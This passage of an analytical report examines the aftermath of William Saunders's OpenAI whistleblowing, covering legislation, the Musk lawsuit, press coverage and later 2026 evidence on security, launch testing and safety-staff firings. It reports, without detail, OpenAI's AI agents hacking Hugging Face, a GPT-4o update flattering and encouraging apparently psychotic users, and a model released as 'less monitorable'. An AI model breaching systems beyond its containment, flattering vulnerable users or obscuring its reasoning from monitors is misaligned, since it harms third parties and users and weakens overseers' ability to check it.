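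AIWI credits the episode with influencing both measures, along with a bill in Michigan. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and Kokotajlo and Russell support one of its campaigns, so it has some reason to overstate the letter's effect. The experts' reference to the group is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show how much the letter changed the law.

Proposals for outside testing and independent oversight have moved more slowly in Washington. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped to have the text of his and Hawley's bill "very, very shortly". Two years later, in September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The shared sponsors and subject do not show that Saunders influenced the 2026 bill.

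### Campaigns and the courts

Critics of OpenAI in Congress had begun using the group's letter before Saunders testified. On 8 August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Warren, 2024) to ask how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received and how many had reached the board. They also requested a full account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a list of who could veto a release. Answers to these last two requests could have helped to test Saunders's later claim that launches took priority over rigour.

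But they misdescribed the Right to Warn letter, writing that its signatories had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The letter made a proposal for the whole industry and contains no such statement about OpenAI. The words closely match Kokotajlo's explanation of his own resignation. Saunders later told the Senate something similar about himself, but Kumar and Nanda had not signed any such judgment of OpenAI.

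In April 2025, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. Twelve former employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders offer a judge information or arguments. Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025) lists William R. Saunders among the twelve. Lessig filed the request.

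Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quoted their main argument, that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up control of the company. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration, accusing Altman of lying to employees about the exit agreements. OpenAI did not respond directly to that accusation. It gave a general statement similar to the one it made that month about the letter to the attorneys general, but this time the remark about former employees at Anthropic was accurate, since Markov worked there.

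The judge rejected the brief on 1 May in Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025). In a footnote quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a forum post by a user called TFD, she explained that the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. She made no finding on whether those assertions were true. TFD points out that she had earlier accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode on the restructuring, when she was considering whether to block it temporarily, so timing may explain the different result.

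Later in 2025, *The OpenAI Files* used Saunders's security claim in the same dispute. According to iAfrica, the report cited his testimony that OpenAI's own engineers could have stolen GPT-4, alongside criticisms from Leike, Toner and others. It called for restoring the nonprofit's authority and the cap on investors' profits, investigating Altman and protecting whistleblowers. Of these measures, Saunders had asked the Senate only for whistleblower protection. His testimony was relevant to whether OpenAI managed risk well, but it did not address whether a profit cap would help. Repeating his security claim also added no new evidence that the security holes had existed.

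### What the press put first

Journalists emphasised Saunders's most dramatic statements. In July 2024, stories about his podcast interview focused on his reference to the Titanic. After the hearing, The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* took its headline from his forecast. It opened with a general charge that OpenAI had neglected security, then covered biological threats and the arrival of AGI before the access-control claim.

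TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* also opened with AGI, then turned to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its discussion of security, halfway through, combined two of Saunders's claims, reporting that OpenAI's preference for fast deployment left vulnerabilities and raised the risk of theft. In his prepared testimony, Saunders had linked fast deployment to weak testing and made the point about theft separately.

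## Were the claims too vague, and has later evidence borne them out?

On the day the Right to Warn letter came out, Casey Newton complained in his technology newsletter, Platformer, that its signatories had revealed very little. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in the New York Times story about the group, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

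Newton also wrote that people who sign such letters fail to connect their broad worries to the products their companies make. He thought they had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice. He had found the harms from language models over the previous year more funny than terrifying, and he expected sceptics to read the letter as another warning of disaster without compelling evidence.

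Kristian Hammond, who directs Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, objected to the letter's choice of subject. He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected to read about bias, misinformation and the loss of control over autonomous systems, but found a discussion of regulation and non-disclosure agreements, which he called "baffling". He accepted that whistleblowers need legal protection, but he wanted the signatories to speak out first and take the consequences, because he thought such clever people would always find other work.

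Both men were writing about the signatories as a group, and neither mentioned Saunders. Hammond's challenge has less force against Saunders than against the six anonymous signatories, because Saunders gave TIME an interview that same week despite fearing he might lose his equity. The signatories were also asking for permission to speak, so their letter naturally dealt with the rules on speaking. Still, they could have used already public facts to show what kind of danger the secrecy might hide.

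Newton partly answered his own criticism by allowing that the charges might seem thin because employees had signed agreements that stopped them from saying more. He thought they should be able to speak openly. The agreements explain why an honest insider might sound vague, but they do not make a vague claim easier to believe, because someone with nothing to reveal could give the same excuse.

Saunders was more specific in his Senate testimony three months later. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that hundreds of employees could have stolen GPT-4, a claim an investigator could test with OpenAI's old access records. He also called for outside testing, which was at least an outline of safer development. But he named no launch when he charged that OpenAI had "repeatedly" put speed ahead of rigour, so that charge was still as hard to check as any of the claims Newton had complained about.

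Those claims concern the years from 2021 to early 2024. OpenAI's models, rules and many of its staff had changed by 2026, so recent events cannot prove what conditions were like when Saunders worked there. They can make his account more or less plausible, and they are more direct evidence for or against his predictions.

### Could insiders have stolen the models?

Most of the later evidence on security concerns weaknesses other than theft by employees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. Blumenthal (2026) called this a failure of safeguards and containment.

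Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman in October about "a slew of cybersecurity incidents" at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the lawmakers thought the incidents stemmed from alignment problems in the models. They did not accuse any employee of stealing a model, so the letter supports Saunders less than that phrase alone suggests.

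A smaller episode is closer to what Saunders described. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, had access to an executive's email for recruiting work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and again asked for the access to be removed.

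If Wang's account is right, OpenAI let an employee keep access to an inbox when she had no reason to have it and had tried to give it up, which is a basic failure of access control. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that permission to reach its sensitive model weights lapses after a set time, but her access to the inbox evidently did not. A company can guard its models much more closely than its email, and Wang's experience cannot show whether OpenAI did so before 2024.

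The researchers also mention that someone leaked information about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site, but deny being the source. Such a leak shows that sensitive knowledge can still leave the company. However, an employee can share an idea from memory, whereas copying GPT-4 would have required access to its files.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in October 2026 that the company was making "significant changes" to strengthen security in its research and testing environments, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Pusateri was answering questions about current practice, and even companies with good security improve it, especially as their systems become more valuable to thieves. His statement should therefore not be read as a late admission that Saunders was right.

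Dated access records from Saunders's time at OpenAI, or internal reports of the vulnerabilities he had in mind, would be much better evidence than any of this, but for now the claim depends mainly on his sworn testimony.

### Did launches come before testing?

The dispute over Bing in India is more useful because the events took place while Saunders was at OpenAI. It is also the one specific complaint Newton found.

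Microsoft described the relevant safeguard, a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, in a response to the British government. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this review, but did not say in that passage whether it did so before any users in India tried the model.

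Some users in India used an early Microsoft chatbot in late 2022. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India reported that a chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled ones that other users received months later from the new Bing. The post is evidence of a test with real users, but not of which model the chatbot used. Semafor reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the chatbot's technology before release.

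Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the New York Times that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there. The article places this confirmation after an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026, but the date is uncertain, and the article is a brief report by a regional outlet.

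If the report is correct, the group's complaint was sounder than it looked in June 2024, and Microsoft's denial was wrong about the model. The claim that the safety board was bypassed rests on Helen Toner's testimony and the magazine's investigation, because the confirmation alone does not establish it.

The India test is weaker evidence for Saunders's charge against OpenAI, because OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. This suggests that the joint board could not reliably stop a launch, but it does not show that OpenAI itself chose speed over rigour.

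OpenAI's own conduct comes into it through what Altman told his board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two problems:

- Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval.
- In winter 2022 he said the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

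The second item is better evidence for Saunders because it concerns OpenAI's account of its safety process while he worked there. But it is still an insider's account retold in a book, and a false assurance about approvals does not prove that the company released a feature without testing it.

Toner also said, in remarks reported during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. *Making AI models is “more like alchemy than chemistry,” Toner says* reports her view that there is no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. That makes Saunders's charge harder to judge, because people who disagree about what counts as rigorous can draw opposite conclusions from the same tests.

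The dispute over GPT-4o concerns a launch after Saunders left. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" safety protocols. OpenAI's statement that it cut no corners is compatible with squeezing the protocols but not with skirting them, because skirting a protocol means avoiding part of it.

In 2025, OpenAI's pre-release testing did not stop a faulty later update to GPT-4o from reaching the public. The update made the model excessively flattering, and Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* describes examples of the model egging on users who appeared to be having psychotic episodes. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

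David Robinson thought this way of working was itself the problem. He resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. Robinson said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, so he was much closer to the launch process than Saunders had been. He had spent three and a half years at the company, which means he probably arrived in spring 2023 and overlapped with Saunders for less than a year.

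Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its guardrails. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making planes or reactors safe.

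He said the company did not change from within because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider large changes, let alone make them. Like Saunders, he concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside. Bot Mutiny reports that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. His essay supports Saunders's general picture of a company that hurries from launch to launch, but it mainly criticises pace, staffing and culture, and most of his time at OpenAI came after Saunders left.

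Pusateri replied that OpenAI makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

This counts in OpenAI's favour. Holding back a model that was ready to launch is harder than promising to, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI always puts release dates first. But OpenAI still decided for itself which tests the model had to pass, and politicians and the press were watching closely at the time. A few weeks earlier, on 3 September, it had released GPT-6 Astra even though it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", meaning that people would find it harder to check its reasoning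 for signs of misbehaviour.

The account most like Saunders's is second-hand. It comes from the House Democrats' letter, which relied on a New York Times report. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

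The executives' reported reply matches Saunders's description of safety work fitted in before a launch date, and the breach gives some support to his warning that OpenAI might miss important dangers. This evidence supports his prediction more strongly than his account of the past, because a company can become more hurried as competition grows.

OpenAI has since built new monitors, which it said raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the breach. That is encouraging, but its engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the replay cannot show how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar. The lawmakers said OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked it to keep the pause until there was independent oversight.

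### Can staff raise concerns safely?

In 2024 OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement agreements that had troubled Saunders, but disputes over why safety staff leave have continued.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false". KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* gives both positions, but the fact that she opposed the plan before she was fired does not show why she was fired.

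The larger dispute began around the start of October, when OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that Saunders had joined after leaving OpenAI. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine some of its internal records.

The three gave their side in public posts and in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. It did not say what he had done wrong or put the reason in writing. Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's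 intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. They write that Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to inspection, and that board members and top executives knew about this work. Balesni says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

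OpenAI says all three researchers mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that they broke its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The company also said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

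Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, though it may have looked like an attempt to hide something. Its use alone doesn't show what the messages said.

The researchers agree that they talked extensively with outsiders, and OpenAI agrees that such work is valuable. The two sides disagree about whether the three researchers shared anything they should not have. OpenAI says its policies were clear at the time, while the researchers say the policies were still being written. An outsider cannot settle the matter without seeing the policies, the messages and the specific allegations. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but withholding them leaves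 the public with little basis for judging its case.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), notes that OpenAI fired the three two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The article argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing is awkward for the company, but an agreement to give evaluators access does not entitle each employee to decide what to share, and OpenAI says its complaint went beyond the sharing of information with evaluators.

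The case also doesn't test the letter's fourth principle, which would protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort, because the three researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential. They want OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's current policy lets staff go to regulators and Congress, but METR and Redwood are private organisations.

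The researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". That is a serious concern even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because people who do not know those grounds may still become more cautious. The House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

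The researchers' letter partly supports OpenAI's view of itself. They write that until the firings they could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent experts, and they call this part of what made the company special. They also say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. But their experience of the company came mostly after Saunders had left. It suggests that staff could speak quite freely in 2025 and much of 2026, but it doesn't show whether they could in his time.
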